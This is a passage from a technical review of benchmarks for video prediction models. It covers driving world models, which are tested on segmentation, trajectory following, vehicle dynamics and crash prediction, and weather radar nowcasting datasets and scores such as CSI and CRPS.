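*Representations Before Pixels* (Karypidis, Gidaris and Komodakis, 2026) uses both scores. Its model, Re2Pix, first predicts the features that DINOv2, a pretrained image network, would extract from future frames, and then uses a diffusion model to generate frames that match them. It receives 13 frames and predicts 12. Cityscapes has hand-labelled classes for one frame in each clip, the fourth predicted frame, so the segmentation score measures predictions only a quarter of a second ahead.

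The table shows results after training on Cityscapes, nuScenes and a third driving dataset, CoVLA. The baseline is a similar diffusion model without the predicted features. The driving world model Vista and NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict 2 had far more pretraining, and Karypidis and colleagues fine-tuned both for this test. None of the models were trained on KITTI in this set-up. FID is the single-frame counterpart of FVD.

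| Model | Cityscapes mIoU, all classes (higher is better) | Cityscapes mIoU, movable classes (higher is better) | Cityscapes FVD (lower is better) | nuScenes depth error (lower is better) | KITTI FID (lower is better) | KITTI FVD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.77 | 60.86 | 52.12 | 0.2438 | 20.02 | 61.02 |
| Re2Pix | 64.63 | 63.52 | 49.03 | 0.2306 | 15.94 | 61.73 |
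| Vista | 63.88 | 62.35 | 84.14 | 0.2304 | 7.95 | 97.96 |
| Cosmos-Predict 2 | 65.69 | 64.85 | 46.22 | 0.2243 | 8.62 | 41.64 |

Re2Pix beats the baseline on segmentation, with a larger lead on movable classes such as cars and people. In a smaller experiment with training only on Cityscapes, its lead on those classes averaged 4.1 points over three sets of samples, well above the variation between sets. The segmentation network also uses DINOv2, so the test might favour a model that bases its predictions on DINOv2's features. When Karypidis and colleagues based Re2Pix on a different image network, SigLIP 2, it kept most of its advantage, scoring 63.0 mIoU compared with 63.5 for the DINOv2 version and 60.6 for the baseline.

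Segmentation scores and FVD can rank models differently. Vista has a much worse FVD than the baseline on Cityscapes but a better mIoU. In another experiment, a version of Re2Pix trained only with the true future features had the best mIoU of the versions compared (64.4) but a poor FVD of 80.9, because its frames were blurry. Segmentation tests layout and is a poor check on sharpness, since a blurred car in the right place still counts as a car.

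Generating the frame also loses information. When Karypidis and colleagues read classes and depth directly from Re2Pix's predicted features instead of from a generated frame, mIoU on Cityscapes rose from 64.6 to 70.5, and depth error on nuScenes fell from 0.231 to 0.187. A system that only needs to know where the cars will be may not need to predict every pixel.

The depth scores are less reliable than the segmentation scores because the reference depths are estimates from another network, Depth Anything V2, rather than measurements. On KITTI, Karypidis and colleagues report only FID and FVD. Re2Pix's FID supports their claim that it generalises better than the baselines, but its FVD is slightly worse than the baseline's. Their comparisons also omit the persistence baseline. Over a quarter of a second, the labels of the last context frame would still be correct for much of the road and sky,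 so it is unclear how much of an mIoU of 65 comes from predicting motion.

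## Do driving video models follow steering commands and handle rare events?

Researchers hope to use driving world models as simulators, to try out manoeuvres without putting a real car at risk. *3D and 4D World Modeling* (Kong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such simulators from plain generators, which people judge mainly on the realism and variety of their output. A simulator also has to show the consequences of a chosen action. If a tester commands a left turn and the model generates a flawless video of a car driving straight on, it is useless for testing the turn, but its FVD may still be excellent.

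Vista generates realistic driving video but often fails to follow commands. *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (2025) lists an FVD of 89.4 for Vista on nuScenes, less than half the 184.0 of GenAD, another driving model. When researchers tested whether Vista followed commands, the motion in its videos matched the command only 31% of the time.

### The trajectory test

GenAD's developers were the first to compare the path shown in a generated driving video with the path the model had received. Vista's developers used a similar method, but neither group released the software that recovers the path. Arai, Ishihara and colleagues (2024), in *ACT-Bench*, built an open version of the test. It has four steps:

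1. Take context frames from a real drive and choose a future path for the car, written as its position at T moments.
2. Give the frames and the path to the model, which generates a video.
3. Run an inverse dynamics model on the video to estimate the path that the camera appears to have followed.
4. Measure the distance between the commanded path and the recovered one.

With cₜ for the commanded position at moment t and rₜ for the recovered position, the average and final displacement errors are:

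ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖cₜ − rₜ‖

FDE = ‖c_T − r_T‖

For example, suppose the command is to drive straight at 10 metres per second for four seconds, but the car in the video drives at 9. It is 1 metre behind the commanded position after one second and 4 metres behind after four. With one measurement per second, ADE is 2.5 metres and FDE is 4 metres.

ACT-Bench contains 2,286 pairs of a nuScenes clip and a path, covering nine manoeuvres such as curving left, stopping and accelerating. The paths come from a separate collection of templates, so the command often differs from what the car did in the original clip. Arai and colleagues removed pairs in which the car's speed differed from the template's starting speed by more than 10 km/h. They also used their inverse dynamics model to classify the manoeuvre in each generated video, and counted how often it matched the command.

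In a test on 4.4-second videos, Terra, which was built by the team running the test, matched the command in 44.11% of cases and Vista in 30.72%. Driving straight at constant speed makes up about 24% of the pairs, so a model that always did this, whatever the command, would score not far below Vista. Part of Terra's lead may come from receiving a command for every frame, while Vista receives only one for every 22 frames.

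Average displacement error (ADE) does not always show that a model has failed to turn. On left curves, Vista has a slightly lower ADE than Terra (3.59 against 3.82 metres), although Arai and colleagues' plots show Vista driving too straight and Terra making the turn. Terra often travels the wrong distance, which raises its ADE as much as missing the bend would. The two errors would have very different consequences at a junction.

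### How much error does the recovery step add?

The inverse dynamics model makes mistakes too. Testers can estimate the size of these errors by running the model on real video, for which they know the true path. The table includes results from *CTRLWAM* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which tested NVIDIA's Cosmos 3-Nano and two versions with further training on 1,434 driving segments of 6.4 seconds.

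| Test | Video | ADE (metres) | FDE (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-Bench | Vista | 4.50 | 8.66 |
| ACT-Bench | Terra | 3.98 | 8.21 |
| ACT-Bench | Real video | 0.81 | 1.59 |
| CtrlWAM | Cosmos 3-Nano | 1.600 | 4.040 |
| CtrlWAM | Cosmos 3-Nano with ordinary further training | 1.023 | 2.803 |
| CtrlWAM | CtrlWAM | 0.981 | 2.671 |
| CtrlWAM | Real video | 0.523 | 1.304 |

The errors in the two tests are not comparable. CtrlWAM's main test uses the car's actual path as the steering command, and a model can partly infer that path from the context frames. ACT-Bench often uses a different path.

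A tester also cannot find the true error by subtracting the real-video error from the measured one. Let pₜ be the position that the generated video shows. By the triangle inequality, the measured error ‖cₜ − rₜ‖ differs from the true error ‖cₜ − pₜ‖ by at most the recovery error ‖pₜ − rₜ‖. If recovery works as well on CtrlWAM's videos as on real ones, the model's true ADE is between 0.46 and 1.50 metres. The range is wider if artefacts in generated video make the inverse dynamics model less accurate.

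For Vista and Terra, the recovery error is small compared with the measured error, so both almost certainly leave the commanded path often. CtrlWAM's advantage over ordinary further training is only 0.042 metres, about a twelfth of the recovery error. The same network measured both models over many clips, so the advantage may be real, but it could also arise if the network were slightly more accurate on one model's videos. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation depends heavily on such networks.

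### Replacing the recorded path

A model that ignores steering commands can still score well on the recorded path by continuing the motion in the context frames, since a car that is already turning left will probably keep turning left. *Orbis 2* (Mittal, Mousakhan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also tests commands for paths that the car did not take. It multiplies either the recorded speed or the recorded yaw rate (how fast the car changes direction) by 0.5 or 1.5, then generates six-second videos on nuPlan-turns, a set of turning scenes from the driving dataset nuPlan. The table gives ADE in metres.

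| Commanded path | Orbis 2 | Epona | Orbis |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 1.24 | 1.40 | 2.30 |
| Half the speed | 0.22 | 1.76 | 1.39 |
| One and a half times the speed | 1.70 | 2.10 | 3.27 |
| Half the yaw rate | 0.59 | 1.81 | 1.31 |
| One and a half times the yaw rate | 2.38 | 2.42 | 3.69 |

Orbis 2 has the lowest error in every row, but the speed rows are weaker evidence than they appear. VGGT, the network that recovers the paths, cannot determine a scene's absolute size, so Mittal and colleagues rescale each recovered path to fit the commanded one before measuring the error. Halving a car's speed while keeping its yaw rate at each moment produces a half-size copy of the original path. If a model ignored the command to slow down, it would produce the full-size path, and the rescaling would hide the error. The yaw-rate rows test steering because changing the yaw rate changes the path's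 shape. In those rows, Orbis 2 clearly leads when the car should turn less, but its error is only 0.04 metres lower than Epona's when the car should turn more.

Peng and colleagues altered the commands on 100 clips, telling the car to brake to a stop, accelerate, or shift left or right. On average, the altered paths were 4, 7 or 11 metres from the recorded ones. All the models they compared followed the commands less accurately as this distance grew. CtrlWAM's training method slowed the decline. In ordinary training, a model of this kind receives a distorted path alongside noisy video of the original drive, so the path and video do not match. CtrlWAM instead runs the distorted path in a simulator and trains on video of that drive.

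*CausalDrive* (Yan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) converts displacement errors into precision and recall scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better. On nuPlan, the paper's real-time model has an ADE-based recall of 0.52, compared with 0.48 for both Vista and Orbis. Vista and Orbis have the same recall even though their FVDs in the same test differ widely, at 323 and 196. The real-time model generates 12.4 frames per second, and a slower version, at about 0.5 frames per second, raises recall only to 0.55.

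Even when the car follows its command, the rest of the scene may respond wrongly. Arai and colleagues gave a model a command to bring the car to a stop behind another vehicle, and the vehicle in front stopped too. The displacement scores would not detect this mistake, because they track only the car with the camera. CtrlWAM can also take commands for other vehicles, but a language model that scored the videos gave it an average of only 18.9% for compliance. Models that never received those commands scored 9 to 11%.

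### Scoring long videos in four-second windows

A simulator may need to run for much longer than a few seconds, and its image quality can decline as the rollout continues. A single FVD score for the whole video can hide this decline, because the first frames closely follow the real context and are usually good enough to offset poor frames later.

Mittal and colleagues therefore split a 16-second video into four consecutive windows of four seconds and compute FVD for each. They summarise the change as FVD-slope. For T windows:

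FVD-slope = (FVD_T − FVD₁) / (T − 1)

Suppose one model's windows score 50, 150, 250 and 350, and another's all score 200. Both average 200, but the first has a slope of 100 and the second a slope of zero.

On nuPlan-turns, NVIDIA's Cosmos-v2.5 has a better FVD than Orbis 2 over the first six seconds (126 against 188), but it degrades about four times as fast. By the fourth window, its FVD has risen by 568 points (a slope of 189 per window), compared with 139 points for Orbis 2 (46 per window). A test that stopped at six seconds would favor Cosmos-v2.5 and miss this difference.

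Orbis 2 first predicts coarse features of the scene twice a second, then fills in detailed frames. Mittal and colleagues compared smaller versions of this design with models that use only one kind of feature.

| Version | FVD over 16 seconds (lower is better) | FVD-slope (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed features only | 170 | 102 |
| Coarse features only | 490 | 48 |
| Coarse features, then detailed ones | 209 | 48 |

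The version with only detailed features has the best FVD over the full 16 seconds but decays twice as fast as the others. The slope can miss poor quality. It is the same for the last two versions even though the coarse one produces frames that lack detail, and a video that is equally bad throughout has a slope of zero. The slope also uses only the first and last windows and shares FVD's bias towards the quality of single frames. It is best read alongside the four separate scores, and it can't replace a check on whether the car is still following its path.

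### Does the car move like a real car?

A generated car can follow the right path in a way that no real car could. On a road with a friction coefficient μ, the tyres limit the car's total acceleration, whether it comes from braking, turning or both:

√(a_forward² + a_sideways²) ≤ μg

With g = 9.8 m/s², a car travelling at 72 km/h needs at least 26 metres to stop when μ is 0.8 and 68 metres when μ is 0.3. Videos may look convincing even if they show the car stopping in the same short distance on dry and icy roads.

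In *VehDyn*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this from two linked simulators. CarSim calculates how the vehicle moves, and CARLA draws the scene. The dataset has ten five-second clips for each of 10,080 combinations, covering every pairing of five vehicles, four friction levels, three manoeuvres, four speeds, 14 scenes and three sun angles. The camera moves rigidly with the vehicle and keeps its body in view, so the video shows it pitching and rolling.

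The benchmark recovers the vehicle's motion from generated video and scores it at three levels. The first measures trajectory error with ADE and FDE. The second compares speed, roll, pitch and yaw with the true values. The third checks whether the motion stays within the friction limit, and whether it changes in the right direction, by the right amount and with the right trend when a condition such as speed or friction changes. The table shows part of the results for four of the twelve models and for the true recordings, which are scored the same way.

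| Video | ADE (metres) | Share of frames within friction limit | Direction of response | Trend of response | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True recordings | 0.51 | 0.900 | 0.722 | 0.803 | 206 |
| DrivingWorld | 1.91 | 0.685 | 0.708 | 0.817 | 507 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 2.43 | 0.591 | 0.646 | 0.746 | 287 |
| LTX-Video 2.5 | 1.67 | 0.686 | 0.563 | 0.539 | 224 |
| Epona | 5.78 | 0.394 | 0.672 | 0.844 | 599 |

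DrivingWorld ranks first overall and LTX-Video third, although LTX-Video's FVD (lower is better) is less than half of DrivingWorld's. DrivingWorld had an advantage because the driving models received the vehicle's path, while general models such as LTX-Video received only a picture and a caption. However, Vista and Epona also received the path and ranked eighth and eleventh. Epona's motion changes with the conditions in the right order, but would usually require more grip than the road offers.

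In *VehDyn*, Wang and colleagues call the trajectory scores nearly saturated because ten of the twelve models score within 20% of the true recordings. This closeness depends on how they convert metres into a score. LTX-Video has the lowest average displacement error (ADE), but it is still more than three times that of the true recordings. Their claim that dynamics remain unsolved is better supported. At the third level, DrivingWorld reaches 91.6% of the true recordings' score, but nine of the models reach 78% or less.

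Errors in the recovered motion are a serious problem for the finer measurements. They mostly explain why the true recordings appear to break the friction limit in 10% of frames. Eleven models have a lower yaw error than the true recordings, and ten have a lower pitch error. LTX-Video has the lowest pitch error, yet it failed to show the car's nose dipping in an emergency-braking example. The benchmark therefore can't reliably rank models on movements this small. The overall score is more trustworthy, since it correlated strongly (0.86) with the ratings of 50 people.

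### Changing one physical detail

VehDyn retrained eleven of its twelve models on its own simulated clips. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from real frames. Each of its 319 tests pairs one frame from nuScenes or the robot dataset DROID with two prompts that differ in a single detail. In one test, a van is driving beside the camera car, and the camera car either accelerates hard or brakes hard. The prompts don't mention which vehicle ends up in front, so the model has to infer it.

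Cai and colleagues vary surface friction, materials, obstacles, and the location, force and timing of actions. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judges each video separately and then the pair together. It checks whether the videos follow their prompts, obey physics and keep the rest of the scene unchanged, and whether the two outcomes differ as they should. Judging the videos only one at a time would miss a model that generated the same footage for "brake gently" and "brake hard".

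None of the nine models scored above 52% on the paired test, and the four open models scored about 28%. Most did much better when the judge considered each video alone. Scores were highest for changes in force, at 40.4%, and as low as 14.2% for changes in surface friction. Cai and colleagues suggest that models respond to changes with obvious visual effects but capture little of physics in general. The judge could partly explain this pattern, since a slightly longer skid is also harder for a vision-language model to detect. But VehDyn's measurements, which do not depend on such a judge, also show models responding poorly to changed conditions.

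### Broader suites: DrivingGen and WorldLens

In *VehDyn*, Wang and colleagues describe two other benchmarks that combine many scores. *DrivingGen* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests both general and driving models on real-world data, and scores realism, image quality and consistency over time. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tests only driving models, on nuScenes. It adds scores for action following, how well a scene can be reconstructed from the video, usefulness for other driving tasks, and human preferences. WorldLens is therefore better for testing whether models follow commands, while DrivingGen is better for comparing driving models with general video generators.

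DrivingGen's trajectory consistency score needs particular care because it rewards steady speed and acceleration. On VehDyn's clips, which include emergency braking, five of the twelve models scored higher than the recordings themselves. DrivingWorld, whose motion was closest to the recordings overall, scored lowest.

### Recorded drives rarely end in a crash

Drivers and safety operators resolve most dangerous situations before anyone is hurt. Datasets such as nuScenes therefore contain few crashes, and the dangerous situations they do record almost always end safely. A model trained on them may learn that a car pulling out ahead will always stop in time. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (November 2026) tests for this bias using dashcam videos of 100 real crashes.

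The study gave models one frame from 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 or 0.5 seconds before impact, along with the camera car's actual path. The models had to predict what other road users would do. People watched the generated videos and recorded whether a collision occurred. When given the frame from half a second before impact, Vista showed a collision in 9% of scenes and another driving model, GEM, in 12%. The study's own model, NWM, showed one in 86%. NWM had trained on a roughly even mix of clips from nuScenes and MM-AU, the accident dataset that also supplied the test scenes. Its training gave extra weight to the areas around other road users.

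Vista and GEM missed many crashes even at half a second, which uncertainty about the future can't explain. Most often, the camera car left its commanded path in the generated video, for example by slowing down. In other videos, both vehicles moved at the same speed or the scene froze, so the gap between them never closed. These two failures accounted for nearly two-thirds of the scenes. Sometimes the other road user swerved or vanished. A model can therefore follow commands in ordinary traffic but fail to follow them when they lead to a crash. An average displacement error over routine clips would not show this.

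The size of the gap between the models is harder to interpret. Vista's training data did not include MM-AU, so unfamiliar footage may have contributed to its low score, and NWM also uses a different training loss. About 40% of NWM's original training clips show crashes, far more than any driver sees, which could bias it toward predicting them. On safe clips from MM-AU, NWM falsely predicted a collision in 8%, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM, but there were only 50 clips. On nuScenes, no model's rate exceeded 1%. Even at a 1% rate, if one clip in 10,000 really ended in a crash, NWM would falsely predict more than 100 crashes for each real one it predicted.

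The same study used the models to choose between two paths. In each of 200 difficult scenes from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, one path succeeded and the other failed. The average driving score was 0.637 with Vista and 0.783 with NWM, while always picking the better path would have given 0.959. In six trials with a real van and a pedestrian dummy, NWM chose to brake at every decision point after the dummy began to cross, and Vista did so at 30% of them. Before the crossing, Vista always correctly chose to continue, while NWM braked unnecessarily in 10% of cases.

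A benchmark can also reward a bias toward safe outcomes. Yan and colleagues commanded aggressive manoeuvres, such as forcing a way into another lane, and counted how often the other cars gave way. The other cars yielded 12.5% of the time in Vista and 82.0% in CausalDrive. But they gave CausalDrive a prompt asking for polite drivers, which Vista cannot use, and the test treats every failure to yield as a false collision. A model in which everyone always gave way would score 100%, even though some real drivers don't give way. A fairer test would compare the yielding rate with that of human drivers in similar situations.

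Rare objects may be easier to add than rare events. *M⁴World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adapted a driving model to trucks carrying trees, using only a few real clips. The model then generated 500 clips, which were added to 50,000 real ones to train an object detector. The detector found 69.7% of these trucks, up from 1.0%, and its accuracy on ordinary objects barely changed. The detector needed to learn what the trucks look like, so this result doesn't show whether the driving model can predict how one would behave in an emergency.

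## What do the weather radar datasets test?

Weather radar datasets test whether a model can use maps from the past 20 to 65 minutes to predict where rain will go next and whether it will strengthen or die out. Meteorologists call this nowcasting, which means forecasting from a few minutes to about six hours ahead. Flood warnings and air traffic control depend on it. Radar archives contain little heavy rain, just as driving datasets contain few crashes, so the makers of radar datasets pick out rainy days or reported storms.

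### From radar maps to video frames

A weather radar sends out radio pulses and measures how strongly raindrops and hail reflect them. These measurements are used to make a new rain map, usually every five to ten minutes. *Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar* (Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues, 2021) explains that physics simulations of the atmosphere forecast rain poorly over the first two hours, partly because they need time to settle after starting. Forecasters have therefore relied on optical flow, which estimates how the rain moved between recent maps and moves the rain in the latest map forward along the same path.

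In the 2015 ConvLSTM paper, Shi and colleagues treated radar maps as video frames. They took the 97 rainiest days from three years of Hong Kong radar data and had models predict the next 15 frames from 5. The frames were six minutes apart, so the predictions covered 90 minutes. They scored the predictions with the critical success index (CSI), which divides hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. ConvLSTM scored 0.577, compared with 0.522 for ROVER, the Hong Kong Observatory's optical-flow method.

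The test had two weaknesses. It counted any rain above 0.5 mm per hour, so drizzle mattered as much as a downpour. Shi and colleagues also cut each day into four-hour blocks and randomly assigned the blocks to training and testing, so a test clip could show a storm that also appeared in the training data a few hours earlier or later. Shi and colleagues argue that a forecaster could also keep updating a model with the day's data, but a forecaster would not have data from later in the day.

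### What a radar frame leaves out

Zhang, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Skilful nowcasting of extreme precipitation with NowcastNet*, describe the change in a rain map x with the continuity equation:

∂x/∂t + (v · ∇)x = s

Here v is the motion that carries the rain along, and s is the rain's growth or decay. A model can estimate v by comparing successive frames. The frames contain much less information about s, which depends on moisture, temperature and winds at different heights, because radar maps of rain show none of these directly. A model can learn what growing storms usually look like, but the maps don't show the warm, moist air that will produce a storm where there is no rain yet.

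Rain also enters the map from outside. In an hour, a storm moving at 60 km/h can cross about 16% of the width of a 384 km map, and the context frames may not show it if it started beyond the edge. Even an ideal model would make errors for these reasons, just as no model can predict the random movements of BAIR's robot arm without the commands sent to the arm.

The SEVIR dataset includes some of the missing information in its lightning records and satellite images, one type of which is sensitive to water vapour, but its standard nowcasting test uses only radar. The review *AI for atmosphere–ocean sciences* describes a model, MetNet-3, that also uses weather station measurements.

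### SEVIR, HKO-7 and DeepMind's UK data

*SEVIR* (Veillette, Samsi and Mattioli, 2020) contains four-hour weather events from across the United States. Each radar pixel shows vertically integrated liquid, an estimate of the total liquid water in the air above one square kilometre, on a scale from 0 to 255. This differs from rainfall at the ground because some of the water may not have fallen yet.

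*Deep Learning for Precipitation Nowcasting* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2017) introduced HKO-7 to provide a larger and harder test than the 97 days of radar data used for ConvLSTM. The table compares both datasets with the UK data that Ravuri and colleagues used at DeepMind.

| Dataset | Region and years | What a pixel shows | Frames | Usual test | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEVIR | United States, 2017–2019 | Liquid water in the column of air | 384 × 384 pixels, every 5 minutes | 13 to 12 (one hour) | Reported storms, and random times with places weighted towards rain |
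| HKO-7 | Around Hong Kong, 2009–2015 | Radar reflectivity at a height of 2 km | 480 × 480 pixels, every 6 minutes | 5 to 20 (two hours) | Rainy days |
| DeepMind's UK data | United Kingdom, 2016–2019 | Estimated rain rate at the surface | 1,536 × 1,280 pixels, every 5 minutes | 4 to 18 (90 minutes) | Training clips weighted towards heavy rain |

HKO-7's pixel values follow a logarithmic scale. Under Shi and colleagues' conversion formula, doubling the rain rate always adds about 17 grey levels out of 255. Predicting 30 mm per hour when the true rate is 60 therefore produces the same squared pixel error as predicting 0.5 mm when it is 1 mm, although only the first mistake could result in no flood warning for a city.

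### How choosing stormy events affects the scores

Even on HKO-7's rainy days, 90% of the pixels show less than 0.5 mm of rain per hour, and only 0.42% show 30 mm or more. A forecast of no rain anywhere would be right for nine pixels in ten. If days weren't selected for rain, dry weather would dominate the average error even more.

Selecting for rain also makes a high CSI easier to get. If rain covers a fraction p of the map and a forecaster marks the same fraction of pixels at random, CSI will average about p / (2 − p). That is 0.05 when rain covers 10% of the map and 0.18 when it covers 30%, although the forecaster has no skill in either case. A CSI from SEVIR is therefore not comparable with one from a drier dataset. Many papers also report the Heidke skill score (HSS), which corrects for hits expected by chance.

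A test made up of storms reveals little about false alarms on quiet days. Shi and colleagues suggest that another model could first predict whether the next day will be rainy, but HKO-7 does not test that step. In SEVIR, Veillette and colleagues centred many events on the place and time of reported severe weather, such as hail, floods and tornadoes. A network could therefore learn to expect the worst weather near the middle of the image, which would not help a forecaster watching a whole country.

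### CSI and misplaced rain

To compute CSI, a tester chooses a threshold and marks each pixel as above or below it in both the forecast and the real map. In the example below, a storm covers ten equally intense pixels and the rest of the map is dry. The squared error is in units of the square of the storm's intensity.

| Forecast | Hits | Misses | False alarms | CSI | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
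| Right place | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Half a storm's width away | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1/3 | 10 |
| A full width away | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| No rain | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A forecast that puts a storm in slightly the wrong place may be useful to someone issuing a warning, unlike a blank map. However, CSI scores both as 0, and the blank map has the lower squared error.

Forecasting rain over too large an area can also raise CSI. Suppose a storm is equally likely to reach any of three separate places. A model that always picks one is right a third of the time, and its CSI over many forecasts is 0.2. If it draws the storm in all three places, every forecast has two false alarms for each hit, and CSI rises to 0.33. Adding a pixel to the forecast rain area improves the expected score whenever its chance of rain exceeds C / (1 + C), where C is the current CSI. At a CSI of 0.33, that threshold is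 one in four. Veillette and colleagues therefore also report a bias score, the forecast rain area divided by the real one, which would be 3 for the forecast with three storms.

Researchers usually average CSI on SEVIR over six thresholds, from 16 to 219 on the 0 to 255 scale. In PredBench, Earthformer's CSI falls from 0.753 at the lowest threshold to 0.164 at the highest. The two lowest thresholds account for more than half of its average, so a model can rank well on mean CSI while missing most of the dangerous weather.

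### Scores that allow for near misses and uncertainty

Neighbourhood scores give credit for rain that is close to the right place. *RainDiff* (2025), which presents a diffusion model for nowcasting, reports CSI after pooling the maps into blocks of 4 by 4 and 16 by 16 pixels. If a block counts as rainy whenever any of its pixels does, then a storm in the wrong part of the right block becomes a hit. The fractions skill score instead compares the share of rainy pixels in a window around each point. With f for the forecast share and o for the observed one:

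FSS = 1 − Σ(f − o)² / (Σf² + Σo²)

Comparing scores with and without pooling can show whether a model misplaces storms or misses them. *Extreme Weather Nowcasting via Local Precipitation Pattern Prediction* (2026) reports that Earthformer's CSI on SEVIR at the highest threshold is 0.145 without pooling and 0.148 with blocks of 16 by 16. Pooling should have raised the score much more if Earthformer had usually predicted intense storms a few kilometres out of place, so the model probably missed many of them.

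Probabilistic scores deal with uncertain futures. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares a set of forecasts with what happened. If X and X′ are two independent forecasts for a pixel and y is the true value:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

A lower continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is better, and for a single forecast it equals the absolute error. Suppose a pixel has an even chance of 10 mm of rain or none. Any single forecast between 0 and 10 mm has an average error of 5 mm, but a set of forecasts with half at 10 mm and half at 0 scores 2.5 mm. Unlike best-of-N scoring, CRPS gives the best expected score to a model with the correct probabilities.

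CRPS computed pixel by pixel does not measure whether the pixels together form a realistic pattern. Random speckle with the right chance of rain at each pixel would score as well as realistic storms. Ravuri and colleagues therefore also computed CRPS for the average and maximum rain over larger areas. Their main neural-network baseline scored about as well as their own model at single pixels, but worse than every other method on areas at least 4 km wide.

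### Can neural networks beat optical flow?

Shi and colleagues compared networks against ROVER on HKO-7 at several rain rates. The table shows some of their results, averaged over the two-hour forecast. ConvGRU is a simpler relative of ConvLSTM, and TrajGRU also learns which neighbouring locations to use as the rain moves.

| Method | CSI, 0.5 mm/h or more | CSI, 10 mm/h or more | CSI, 30 mm/h or more |
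|---|---|---|---|
| Last frame repeated | 0.402 | 0.157 | 0.069 |
| Optical flow (ROVER) | 0.476 | 0.215 | 0.107 |
| ConvGRU, ordinary loss | 0.548 | 0.214 | 0.071 |
| ConvGRU, weighted loss | 0.549 | 0.279 | 0.178 |
| TrajGRU, weighted loss | 0.553 | 0.284 | 0.186 |

With an unweighted loss, ConvGRU clearly beat optical flow at detecting any rain, but for the heaviest rain it was hardly better than repeating the last frame. Shi and colleagues then weighted errors by rain rate, with weights from 1 for light rain to 30 for the heaviest. This more than doubled the network's CSI at 30 mm per hour and barely changed it at 0.5 mm per hour. Across the methods they tested, the weighted absolute error correlated strongly with CSI for the heaviest rain (rank correlation −0.92), while unweighted squared error hardly correlated with it at all (−0.01).

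They conclude that every network trained with the weighted loss outperforms optical flow. The evidence is weak for the simplest network in heavy rain. Its CSI at 30 mm per hour was 0.109, and its lead over ROVER was about as large as the variation between repeated training runs.

Optical flow was also a strong baseline on SEVIR. Veillette and colleagues trained a U-Net network on squared error, and it beat persistence but not optical flow on CSI. A version with adversarial training beat optical flow for moderate rain at lead times beyond about 25 minutes, but not at the next threshold they plotted. PredBench does not include optical flow, so its SEVIR table does not show whether any of its networks beats it.

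### What meteorologists preferred

DeepMind's 2021 model, DGMR, generates several possible forecasts. Ravuri and colleagues trained it adversarially against two networks, one that checks single frames and one that checks sequences. A further penalty keeps the average of its forecasts close to the observed rain.

Fifty-six meteorologists at the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, then ranked forecasts by accuracy and value. Each meteorologist judged ten cases with medium rain and ten with heavy rain. The form showed the starting map, the real rain 30, 60 and 90 minutes later, and unlabelled forecasts from three methods in random order. The methods were DGMR, the widely used optical-flow system PySTEPS, and an attention-based network. The meteorologists ranked DGMR first in 89% of the medium-rain cases and 90% of the heavy-rain cases.

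One would not have predicted such a large preference from the CSI scores. All three networks that Ravuri and colleagues tested, including DGMR, beat PySTEPS on CSI. But by 90 minutes, the attention network's forecasts had lost so much detail that their effective resolution was 16 km, compared with 1 km for the data. In interviews, meteorologists called that network's forecasts "too bland" and said that PySTEPS made many errors in position and intensity. Some also criticised DGMR for letting heavy rain fade by 90 minutes.

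The meteorologists saw the actual outcome before ranking the forecasts, which a working forecaster cannot do. Zhang and colleagues addressed this in 2023 when they asked 62 meteorologists in China to compare their own model, NowcastNet, with DGMR and other methods. The meteorologists made some rankings with the outcome visible and others without it. They ranked NowcastNet first in 75.8% of US cases with the outcome and 71.9% without. For Chinese cases, the figures were 67.2% and 64.4%. The small drop suggests that meteorologists can recognise a good forecast fairly well before the outcome is known, though they may partly be judging how realistic it looks.

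### Did diffusion fail on SEVIR?

PredBench's SEVIR results seem to conflict with the meteorologists' preference for models that generate sharp, varied futures. Earthformer has the highest mean CSI of the twelve models, at 0.439. The other ten deterministic models score between 0.384 and 0.435, while the diffusion model MCVD scores 0.083.

Scoring a single sample from a probabilistic model like MCVD does penalize the model, but only up to a limit. As with the pixel that could turn out black or white, a sample drawn from the correct distribution has twice the expected squared error of the best deterministic forecast. A perfect probabilistic model would therefore have at most twice Earthformer's squared error. Earthformer's root mean squared error is 12.85 on the 0 to 255 scale, so the perfect model's should be at most about 1.4 times that, or about 18.

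MCVD's error is 130.9, which is worse than predicting a uniform grey map with every pixel at 127.5, since that map could never be off by more than 127.5 at any pixel. This result points to a failure in training, sampling or data scaling, and provides almost no evidence about diffusion as a method.

The cause of MCVD's 0.083 on SEVIR is unclear. Wang and colleagues trained MCVD on SEVIR at the highest learning rate they used for that model, but they used the same rate on RoboNet, where MCVD had the best FVD. On SEVIR, they checked only Earthformer against its original code, and they report repeated training runs only for PredRNN++, on two other datasets. The 0.083 is therefore not reliable enough to use in any comparison of model types.

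Later papers show that diffusion models work well on the same data. *NowcastDiT* (2026) found that a standard diffusion transformer was already competitive with specialised nowcasting models. Its adapted version improved CSI over the strongest baselines by 8.7% on SEVIR and 15.1% on MRMS, a US radar dataset.

*Diffusion-Based Refinement for Kilometer-Scale Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) tests single samples more directly, comparing each of 30 diffusion forecasts with the deterministic model exPreCast on a full year of Korean data. The diffusion forecasts' CSI was higher by 0.017 to 0.033, depending on the rain rate, and varied by at most 0.0008 between samples. Their root mean squared error was also lower, so better modelling can evidently outweigh the penalty for sampling.

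### Comparing recent results

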